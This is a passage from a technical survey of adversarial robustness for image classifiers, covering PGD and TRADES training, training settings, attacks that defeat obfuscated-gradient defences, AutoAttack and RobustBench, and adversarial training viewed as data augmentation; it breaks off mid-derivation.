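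The alternation between attacker and trainer may also fail to converge. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved that this can happen even for a linear classifier, when each side gives its best response to the other's last move. A robust equilibrium exists in their model, but the alternation can fail to reach it. PGD training changes the weights only slightly before each new attack, so the proof does not directly apply to it.

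### Different losses for the attacker and the trainer

The min-max problem is a zero-sum game because the attacker maximizes the same loss that the trainer minimizes. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the two sides need different losses.

The trainer and the attacker both ultimately care about the number of misclassified images. Suitably scaled, the cross-entropy is an upper bound on that number, so the trainer can limit the errors by lowering it. Raising it doesn't guarantee the attacker more errors, because the bound can rise without any new misclassification.

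An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example. With ten classes, one perturbation might give the correct class a probability of 0.12, one other class 0.08 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, but the loss is 2.12. A second perturbation might give the correct class 0.48 and one wrong class 0.52, which causes a misclassification with a loss of only 0.73. The attacker would choose the first perturbation because its loss is higher.

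Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise the margin loss, while the trainer still minimises the cross-entropy. Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), searches separately for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. They prove that whenever an adversarial example exists, a perturbation that exactly maximises the margin will produce one. This guarantee does not apply to the practical algorithm, because a gradient search can stop at a poor local maximum.

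The comparison between PGD training and BETA used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ten attack steps and tested with Auto-PGD. At each method's best checkpoint, robust accuracy was 44.36% with PGD training and 44.32% with BETA, while clean accuracy was 83.71% and 85.37%, respectively. At the last checkpoint, robust accuracy had fallen to 42.62% with PGD training and was 44.12% with BETA. BETA was therefore no more robust at its best, but it lost less robustness late in training. It also needs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10, compared with one for PGD, and would need 99 on CIFAR-100.

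### The 2017 experiments

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and a layer of 1,024 units. With ordinary training, the network correctly classified 99.2% of clean test digits but only 6.4% under FGSM with ε = 0.3. After PGD training, its clean accuracy was 98.8%, and the strongest white-box attack they tried, 100 PGD steps with 20 restarts, reduced accuracy to 89.3%.

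On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet and a version ten times as wide, with ε = 8/255. The table gives test accuracy for both networks under three kinds of training:

| Network | Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Unaltered | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
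| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM rows show why the inner search has to be strong. Both networks classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, but they misclassified every PGD image. FGSM produces such a narrow range of perturbations that a network can learn to recognise them, an effect known as label leaking.

Mądry and colleagues also invited outsiders to attack their networks. By the 2018 conference version, they had received about fifteen submissions for MNIST, and the best black-box attack left the network with roughly 93% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, nobody had beaten their own black-box attack, which left 64% accuracy. They called the white-box result on CIFAR-10 significant but "still far from satisfactory".

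The MNIST network and the wide CIFAR-10 network both reached 100% accuracy under PGD on their training images. The optimisation had therefore succeeded, and the CIFAR-10 network's low accuracy under PGD on new images, 45.8%, came from a failure to generalise.

The MNIST network was small enough to inspect. Only three of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, and each had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter, together with the ReLU, sets every pixel below some threshold to zero. The researchers built this and other learned features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but the network misclassified every test image under PGD attack.

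### Network size

A robust classifier has to keep the whole epsilon ball around each image on the correct side of its decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes. A boundary that separates the images may still cut through many of their epsilon balls, so robustness usually requires a more complicated boundary.

To test how much capacity this takes, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 hidden units. They doubled its size repeatedly, up to 16 times the original. Small networks trained on unaltered images classified digits well, but under PGD training they ended up predicting the same class for every image, which made their predictions perfectly stable but useless. Larger networks avoided this, and their loss on PGD examples fell as their size increased.

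On CIFAR-10, widening the network reduced the average training loss on PGD examples from 1.11 to 0.0218. Test accuracy under PGD rose by only 2.1 percentage points, while clean accuracy rose by 7.9. The wider network fit the perturbed training images much better, but most of that improvement did not carry over to perturbed test images.

### TRADES

PGD adversarial training replaces every image with its perturbed version, so the unaltered image never enters the loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, keep both versions. They start by splitting the robust error, the share of images that fail under attack, into two parts:

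robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of images that the model gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share of images that it gets right but that are within ε of the decision boundary. A model with 90% clean and 50% robust accuracy has a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 40%.

Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part. Write f(x) for the vector of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes:

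minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ [ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + β · max over δᵢ, with ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε: L(f(xᵢ), f(xᵢ + δᵢ)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second is a cross-entropy between the predictions for the unaltered and perturbed images, and it increases as those predictions diverge. The paper writes the weight β as 1/λ.

TRADES also changes the attacker's goal from pushing the prediction away from the label, as in PGD training, to pushing it away from the network's own prediction on the unaltered image. The search cannot start at that image because the two predictions agree there and the pixel gradient is zero, so Zhang and colleagues first add a little random noise. The second term uses no label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

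β sets the balance between the two terms. At β = 0, TRADES is ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues measured its effect on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, using an L∞ limit of 0.031 and a 20-step PGD test:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The first increases in β add a lot of robustness for each point of clean accuracy lost, and later increases add much less. Raising β from 2 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raises robustness by 2.4 points. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the whole range of β.

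TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy with a WideResNet-34-10 and β = 6. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.30% clean accuracy, and 47.04% robust accuracy under the same attack. TRADES also won a defence competition at NeurIPS 2018, ahead of about 2,000 other submissions.

### Settings that change the result

Some of that lead over PGD training had little to do with the objective. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that the released TRADES code stops training one epoch after lowering the learning rate, which scales the weight updates. Robust accuracy on test images tends to fall later in training, and benchmarks had found that stopping PGD training early matched almost all the later published improvements, including TRADES.

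Pang and colleagues then compared the settings in more than twenty published methods. Training ran for anywhere from 30 to 300 epochs, with batches of 32 to 256 images. To see which settings matter, they changed them one at a time, always using PGD training on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. These are some of their results for a WideResNet-34-10:

| Setting | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
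| Baseline (weight decay 0.0005) | 86.07% | 52.19% |
| Weight decay 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% |
| Weight decay 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% |
| Batch normalisation in evaluation mode | 87.38% | 51.93% |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 86.09% | 53.00% |
| Softplus instead of ReLU | 86.60% | 52.70% |

Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. It had the largest effect in the table, lowering robust accuracy by up to 5.8 points while clean accuracy hardly changed. Someone who tuned the setting on clean accuracy alone would not notice the drop. Mądry and colleagues had used 0.0002, and many later papers copied that value.

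Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network to a standard mean and spread. In training mode, it computes the mean and spread from the current batch, and in evaluation mode it uses running averages from earlier batches. Either mode can be active while PGD builds the perturbations. Across six architectures, using evaluation mode for this step raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most about a third of a point in either direction.

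Label smoothing moves part of the target probability from the correct class to the others, so that training does not push the network towards complete certainty. Moderate smoothing improved accuracy against AutoAttack by up to 0.8 points. Pang and colleagues advise caution because label smoothing can also weaken the gradients that attacks rely on, making a model look more robust than it is.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects robustness. On a ResNet-18, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum gave 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack, and Adam gave 44.04%. Raising the learning rate or ε gradually at the start of training made almost no difference. Using fewer PGD steps early in training raised clean accuracy by three to four points but lowered AutoAttack accuracy by about two.

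These effects are as large as many of the gains reported for new methods. The settings in the TRADES code and in a widely used version of PGD training could alone shift robust accuracy by about five points. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with better settings, it set a record on the AutoAttack benchmark at the time. They tested only CIFAR-10 and caution that the best settings may differ on other data.

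### The recipe in 2026

The basic loop has changed little since 2017. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use what they describe as the state-of-the-art recipe, which dates from 2023. For WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it consists of:

- the TRADES objective with β = 5
- ten PGD steps of 2/255, with ε = 8/255
- SGD with momentum 0.9 and weight decay 0.0005
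- a learning rate that starts at 0.2 and falls along a cosine curve
- weight averaging with a factor of 0.995
- a large supply of generated training images, from one million to 50 million on CIFAR-10

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights. At each update, the copy becomes 99.5% of its old value plus 0.5% of the current weights, which smooths out fluctuations over the last few hundred updates. The generated images come from a diffusion model, a network that produces pictures by removing noise step by step.

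Vision transformers need different settings, so Huang and colleagues train them with the Lion optimiser instead of SGD and use a weight decay of 0.5. On ImageNet, they fine-tune a network that has already learned general visual features for 100 epochs, with β = 10 and only three PGD steps.

With 20 million generated images, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with this recipe reaches 92.44% clean and 67.31% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues raise these figures to 93.17% and 67.86% by adding a term that pulls the classifier's internal representation of each perturbed image towards the diffusion model's representation of the same picture. With the same term and 50 million generated images, a vision transformer reaches 95.13% and 72.03%. Its clean accuracy is about the same as that of the wide network Mądry and colleagues trained on unaltered images.

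## How robustness is tested, and the defences that failed the test

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one adversarial example to show that the prediction for an image can be changed, while a defender has to show that no attack can change it. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Certified methods give a lower bound, but it is often far below the true figure.

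Running several attacks tightens the bound if the tester combines the results image by image. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 5 out of ten and another breaks images 4 to 8. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, but the model classifies only images 9 and 10 correctly under both, so the combined accuracy is 20%.

### Obfuscated gradients

PGD needs a pixel gradient that leads towards higher loss. A defence can therefore stop PGD by spoiling the gradient, while the adversarial examples stay where they were. The general name for this is gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the masking follows from the way someone designed the defence, and they distinguish three forms:

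- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step without a useful derivative or a numerically unstable one.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary from run to run, because the defence randomises the image or the network. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, such as a loop that feeds a network's output back into it many times. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the stages, and the product shrinks towards zero or becomes enormous.

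Rounding is a simple case of shattering. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. The rounded value is constant between jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot move from its starting point. But with ε = 8, an attacker can still raise a pixel from 110 to 118, which changes its rounded value by 32 levels, from 96 to 128.

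To attack such a defence, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence unchanged to get the prediction, but computes the gradient with a similar, smooth function in place of the step that has no useful gradient. Rounding changes the image only slightly, so its replacement can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps.

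If a defence uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). If a defence runs a very long computation, the attacker can search over a different variable, chosen so that the defence does not change the resulting images and the gradient need not pass through that computation.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a masked gradient:

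- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on ε fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.
- Random sampling inside the epsilon ball finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger ε does not help the attacker.

They warn that the list may not cover every case. PGD-trained networks can also show these signs when attacked under a norm other than the one used in training. For example, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resisted PGD but not a black-box attack under L2.

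### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to the nine uncertified defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers argued for white-box robustness. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, each within the threat model that its designers had chosen. These are the results where an earlier accuracy is available for comparison:

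| Defence, without adversarial training | Data and limit | Earlier accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations (strongest) | ImageNet, L2 | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, L∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They combined it with adversarial training, using their own attack for the encoded inputs, and reported 80% robust accuracy. In their results, black-box examples from another network lowered the accuracy further, to 67%, which is one of the five signs. BPDA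 lowered it to 30%, well below what PGD adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had learned to resist only the weak attack used in its training.

The designers of random resizing had considered an attack over a larger set of random choices and dismissed it as computationally impossible. EOT needs only a sample of those choices at each step, and it reduced accuracy to zero. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards more probable ones, and its designers had argued that differentiating through that process was impractical. BPDA skips the process when computing gradients. The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which applies a similar idea to MNIST and kept 55% accuracy.

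PGD adversarial training was one of the two defences without obfuscated gradients. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, close to the 45.8% in the original paper. The other was a variant called cascade adversarial training. Its reported accuracy was only 16% at about half that ε, and it kept 15% when tested.

PGD training adds no rounding, randomness or loop to the network, so the attacker's gradient stays usable. Gradient attacks succeeded about as often as Mądry and colleagues, whose own evaluation had already included the checks for all five signs, had said they would. Training against a strong attack also matters. The FGSM-trained networks of 2017 had no extra components either, but PGD attacks still broke them.

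### Distillation, transformations and detectors

Defensive distillation, an earlier defence, trains a network to reproduce the output probabilities of a previous network, with all the logits divided by a large constant during training. At test time the logits are no longer divided, and they become so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. An attacker can restore the gradient and break the defence by dividing the logits by a large constant again.

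Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found the same symptom in a newer defence, which replaces the usual training loss with the distance between an image's features and a fixed centre for its class. The largest logit was near 0 and the rest were near −200. Dividing the logits lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. The researchers then dropped the cross-entropy and used PGD to move the features towards the centre of each wrong class in turn, which lowered accuracy to below 0.5%.

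Input transformations try to remove the perturbation before the classifier sees the image. The ICLR 2018 collection included cropping, JPEG compression and "quilting", which rebuilds an image from patches of clean ones. Its strongest version went from over 60% to 0%, as the table shows. ME-Net, from 2019, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the remainder. Its designers had attacked it with BPDA but computed each gradient from a single random draw. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 draws at each step:

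| ME-Net on CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | One draw per step | 40 draws per step |
|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial training | 35% | 15% |
| With adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

The same ResNet-18 architecture keeps more than 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding the transformation weakened the defence, probably because the training attack was again too weak to find the worst perturbations. Surprisingly, when Tramèr and colleagues removed the reconstruction step and attacked only the classifier, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on masked and reconstructed images, a kind of data augmentation, seems to have produced a little real robustness.

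Other defences, called detectors, reject suspicious images. *The Odds are Odd* describes one that adds random noise to an image and checks how much the gaps between logits change. The paper reports that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples at L∞ 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce examples that are easy to detect. PGD produces unusually confident mistakes, and attacks that look for the smallest perturbation stop right next to the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the prediction.

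They instead used PGD to make the logits match those of an ordinary image from another class. This cut the detection rate to 17%, or to 10% for a version of the detector that used ten sources of noise and needed more computation. When they also averaged the attack over the noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the rate of false alarms on clean images. A detector in the 2018 set, based on the distance from an image to its neighbours, failed even against an attacker who did not know it existed. It did not detect high-confidence adversarial examples, and accuracy was 5%.

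A detector built from adversarially trained networks, one for each class, kept more of its robustness. Its best version had a reported robust accuracy of 55% when allowed to reject 5% of clean images. A stronger attack reduced this to 37%, which is less than ordinary PGD adversarial training provides.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence after the details of that defence are final. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers tested against such attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether this testing meant the newer defences were sound, they selected thirteen from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, to cover a variety of ideas. All thirteen fell well short of their reported results, and most were no more robust than a baseline without the defence.

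The successful attacks were mostly simpler than those in the original papers, and they used only known tools. Many of the original evaluations had failed for ordinary reasons. One defence trains several networks to make different mistakes, and its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 after a ten-step PGD attack. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%. Using 250 steps lowered it to 10%, three repetitions lowered it to 7%, and a different kind of attack on the images still classified correctly lowered it to 0%.

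Another team had left the sign function out of its L∞ PGD code, so each step was proportional to the gradient. The cross-entropy gradient can be 100,000 times smaller on a confident prediction than on an uncertain one, so the attack hardly changed images that the model classified confidently. It succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% with the margin loss. Tramèr and colleagues inspected the code because the two losses are similar and should not have produced such a large gap.

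A defence called k-winners-take-all is designed to mask gradients. In each layer it keeps the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the image alters which outputs survive and the loss jumps. The gradient at one point is therefore a poor guide to the loss nearby. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random perturbations at each step to recover the overall slope. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 13.1% to 0%. When the network also had adversarial training, it fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, which means that adding k-winners-take-all had removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally gives.

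None of the attacks Tramèr and colleagues used would have worked on all thirteen defences. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, which makes it hard to use such attacks to compare hundreds of models.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. It has four parts:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
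3. FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, also aimed at nine classes.
4. Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses the model's scores, without gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries.

Auto-PGD replaces PGD's fixed step size with one that shrinks when progress stalls. The step size starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole L∞ ball, so that the search explores the ball before smaller steps climb to a local maximum of the loss. In a 100-step run, the attack checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the image with the highest loss so far.

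Each update also mixes in a quarter of the previous move, which smooths the path.

The DLR loss deals with the vanishing gradient of the cross-entropy. For an untargeted attack it is

−(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the gap that the margin loss uses. With logits of 10, 7 and 4 and the first class correct, the loss is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 still gives −0.5, whereas the cross-entropy gradient would round to zero. The targeted version replaces the best wrong logit with that of the chosen class and adjusts the denominator.

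Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The one exception differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had used PGD with 180 restarts. These CIFAR-10 results are for L∞ limits of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031:

| Defence | Clean | Reported robust | AutoAttack |
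|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 52.4% | 18.50% |
| Restricted hidden space | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 15.5% | 0.26% |
| Class-centre loss | 93.52% | 31.4% | 0.00% |

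The public model in the table's first row may not be the wide network for which Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8%, because that network had a slightly different clean accuracy, 87.3%. The stronger test lowers the figure by only two or three points, whether one starts from 45.8% or from the 47.04% listed for the public model.

The class-centre loss in the last row is the defence whose logits lay near −200. Its accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. A second version of the defence, with adversarial training added, kept 43.48% accuracy. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced the accuracy of the PGD-trained network in the first row to 44.75%, and the other three attacks together reduced it by less than one more percentage point.

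### What RobustBench accepts

Croce and colleagues decided that comparing models reliably with AutoAttack required limits on what could enter RobustBench, so they exclude three kinds of defence:

- models whose pixel gradients are generally zero, for example because they round the input
- models with any randomness in their predictions
- models that run an optimisation loop for each image they classify

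These correspond closely to the three forms of obfuscated gradients. Croce and colleagues argue that such uncertified defences mostly hinder gradient attacks without adding much robustness. They acknowledge that the rules could bias the leaderboard, and promise to relax them if a reliable standard test appears. The ban on randomness also excludes the usual form of diffusion purification, which adds random noise to an image before cleaning it.

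A leaderboard entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, so that the maintainers can run the test themselves. Provisional entries can omit the model, but they are marked as unverified. Anyone may submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard then shows the lowest known accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure.

AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, since a black-box attack should add almost nothing at that stage. The k-winners-take-all network prompted this rule. Square Attack caused much of the drop in the network's accuracy to 18.50%, and using 30 restarts instead of one lowered it to 7.40%.

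The rules do not exclude weak defences, which stay on the list with their low scores. An early edition of the leaderboard, in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, included four defended models that were hardly more robust than an ordinarily trained network. Their robust accuracies were between 0.00% and 1.35%, while their clean accuracies were all about 90% or more.

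### Weak points that remain

Papers still often report accuracy under PGD with the cross-entropy loss alone. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (April 2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured how much this can overstate the robustness of a modern PGD-trained network. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 kept 70.28% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 67.29% under the targeted DLR version. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, at 44.06% against 38.81%. The targeted attack took about seven times as long on CIFAR-10 because it repeats the search for each class. They achieved most of the targeted attack's extra reduction in accuracy with a single search that starts with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR. With a few extra steps at the start to guide the search, this attack reduced accuracy to 67.44% in about the same time as the cross-entropy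 version.

Measurements of how an attack progresses are a poor substitute for a stronger attack, and a smooth loss curve is weak evidence that a network is robust. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* recorded every PGD step on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Adversarially trained networks with clearly different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients. The number of steps before the first misclassification distinguished them better.

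Even the full AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of models that satisfy RobustBench's rules. MeanSparse, from 2024, adds an operation that removes small variations around the mean from the internal features of an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, it raised the best network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. RobustBench lists a lower accuracy of 73.10% under Auto-PGD combined with BPDA, which sends a usable gradient past the added operation. This is slightly below the 73.71% measured without MeanSparse. The leaderboard's warning column had not marked the AutoAttack result as unreliable.

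The same thing happened on CIFAR-100. MeanSparse raised a network's accuracy under attack from 42.67% to 44.78%, and the adapted attack reduced it to 42.25%. For the original network, which was adversarially trained but did not use MeanSparse, RobustBench lists MALT, a newer attack from 2024, as the strongest so far. MALT lowered that network's accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%.

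## Adversarial training as data augmentation renewed at every step

PGD adversarial training withstood the attacks that broke most other defences. Many researchers count it as data augmentation because it changes only the training images and adds nothing to the network. The comparison dates from the paper that introduced adversarial examples, in which Szegedy and colleagues argued that the distortions usually used for data augmentation are statistically inefficient because the distorted copies of an image are highly correlated. They proposed choosing distortions that exploit the current model's weaknesses. They likened this to hard-negative mining, a computer-vision technique that finds the examples a model gets wrong and emphasises them in the next round of training.

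### The two objectives

Ordinary augmentation minimises an average over random changes t, such as crops and flips, drawn from a fixed distribution D:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ [ average over t from D: L(θ, t(xᵢ), yᵢ) ]

PGD training aims at the highest loss in the epsilon ball:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε: L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ]

*PDA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presents nearly the same pair, with Gaussian noise as the random change, and describes both as augmentation.

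In practice, adversarial training is closer to data augmentation than the formulas suggest, because PGD starts from a random point and rarely reaches the exact maximum, so its changes are also random. But their distribution, unlike that of a random crop, depends on the image, its label and the current weights. The training update ignores the dependence on the weights, and Danskin's theorem justifies this only under ideal conditions. The dependence on the label makes label leaking possible, as in the FGSM-trained networks.

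### Online augmentation, with or without the originals

*OnlineAugment* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes offline from online augmentation. Offline methods fix their rules before the main training run. AutoAugment, for example, searches for a good combination of image operations and then applies it throughout training. Online methods adapt their changes to the data to suit the current model.

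Tang and colleagues train a second network to produce the changes, alternating its updates with the classifier's. Its objective has three terms. The first favours changes that raise the classifier's training loss, the second favours changes that help the classifier on a separate batch of images, and the third keeps the altered image close to the original, because purely adversarial changes can become meaningless. In PGD training, the epsilon ball keeps the altered image close to the original, but nothing favours perturbations that help the classifier on other images. Tang and colleagues wanted better clean accuracy, while PGD training aims at robustness.

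PGD training is online in this sense, and so was its FGSM predecessor. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that they continually updated their "supply of adversarial examples" to match the current model.

Methods differ in what they do with the original images. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, replaced part of it continuously, and mixed it into the original training set. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and perturbed images equal weight:

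½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + δ, y)

Mądry and colleagues replaced every image with its perturbed version. Minimising the maximum loss over the ball still limits the clean loss, because the ball contains the original image. But lowering the clean loss further does not reduce the training objective while a perturbed version has a higher loss. Adding the clean loss to the objective changes this, but puts less emphasis on the worst case.

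### Why a fixed set of adversarial images protects poorly

It would take less computation to attack an ordinary network once, add the resulting images to the training set and retrain. *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024) reports such an experiment. The retrained network resisted about 90% of the adversarial examples it was retrained on, but new ones that fooled it were easy to make.

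Training only on a fixed set of adversarial examples can fail even for a model with one input. Suppose the input is 0.1 for every positive example and −0.1 for every negative one. Ordinary training gives the input a positive weight. An attacker with ε = 0.2 then lowers the positive examples to −0.1 and raises the negative ones to 0.1. A model trained only on these altered examples learns a negative weight, so it fits them perfectly but misclassifies all the original ones.

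Renewing the perturbations prevents this. As soon as the weight turns negative, the attacker reverses direction and moves the positive examples to 0.3 and the negative ones to −0.3. The model gets these badly wrong, so the loss pushes the weight towards zero from both sides. The model learns to ignore an input that the attacker can reverse, which is the best it can do.

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) compares fixed and renewed perturbations, using logistic regression to predict from personal data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker can change six numerical attributes, such as age and hours worked. At ε = 0.2, measured in standard deviations, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) was 40.38% with fixed adversarial data and 72.54% with renewed data. The fixed-data result is below the 50% expected from guessing,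 while an ordinarily trained model in the main experiment still had 64.12% at ε = 0.3. A reversal like the one in the example could explain the low fixed-data result, though other causes are possible. The gap between fixed and renewed data may be smaller for deep image networks, where the harmful direction differs from image to image.

Training on a fixed set of adversarial examples can also seem to give more robustness than it does. In *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that stores explicit categories and sees each training example only once. On four image data sets, training on examples made against a fixed earlier model seemed to work when the test perturbations came from other models, but the robustness collapsed when the attack targeted the final model.

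For deep networks on CIFAR-10, adversarial perturbations lose their effect gradually. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that adversarial images from one epoch remain largely effective in later ones, whereas ordinary random crops are independent between epochs. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) tested a finished, adversarially trained ResNet-50 on images made with its own weights from earlier epochs, and the network classified those from the first epochs almost as well as clean images. Perturbations therefore probably don't need to be renewed at every step, but a set made once at the start would soon add little to the clean data.

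### Random noise of the same size

If variety near each image were enough, random noise inside the epsilon ball would do. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST with ε = 0.25:

| Training images | Error on FGSM images |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.4% |
| ε added to or subtracted from each pixel at random | 86.2% |
| Uniform noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% |
| Unaltered and FGSM | 17.9% |

The second row is the fairest control because it changes each pixel by exactly as much as FGSM does. Only the signs of the changes differ, and that difference accounts for nearly the whole effect.

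The result holds for modern networks and stronger attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise and measured 94.17% accuracy on clean images and 0% under AutoAttack. Noise training preserved an ordinary network's clean accuracy but also its vulnerability to attack. With PGD training, the same architecture reached 83.83% on clean images and 46.34% under AutoAttack.

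### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the difference between noise and an attack can be calculated exactly. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the score be w·x + b. The logistic loss is

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

A perturbation adds w·δ to the score. The attacker wants y(w·δ) to be as low as possible, so each pixel moves by ε against its weight, and the total shift is −ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), or −ε‖w‖₁. The worst-case loss is therefore

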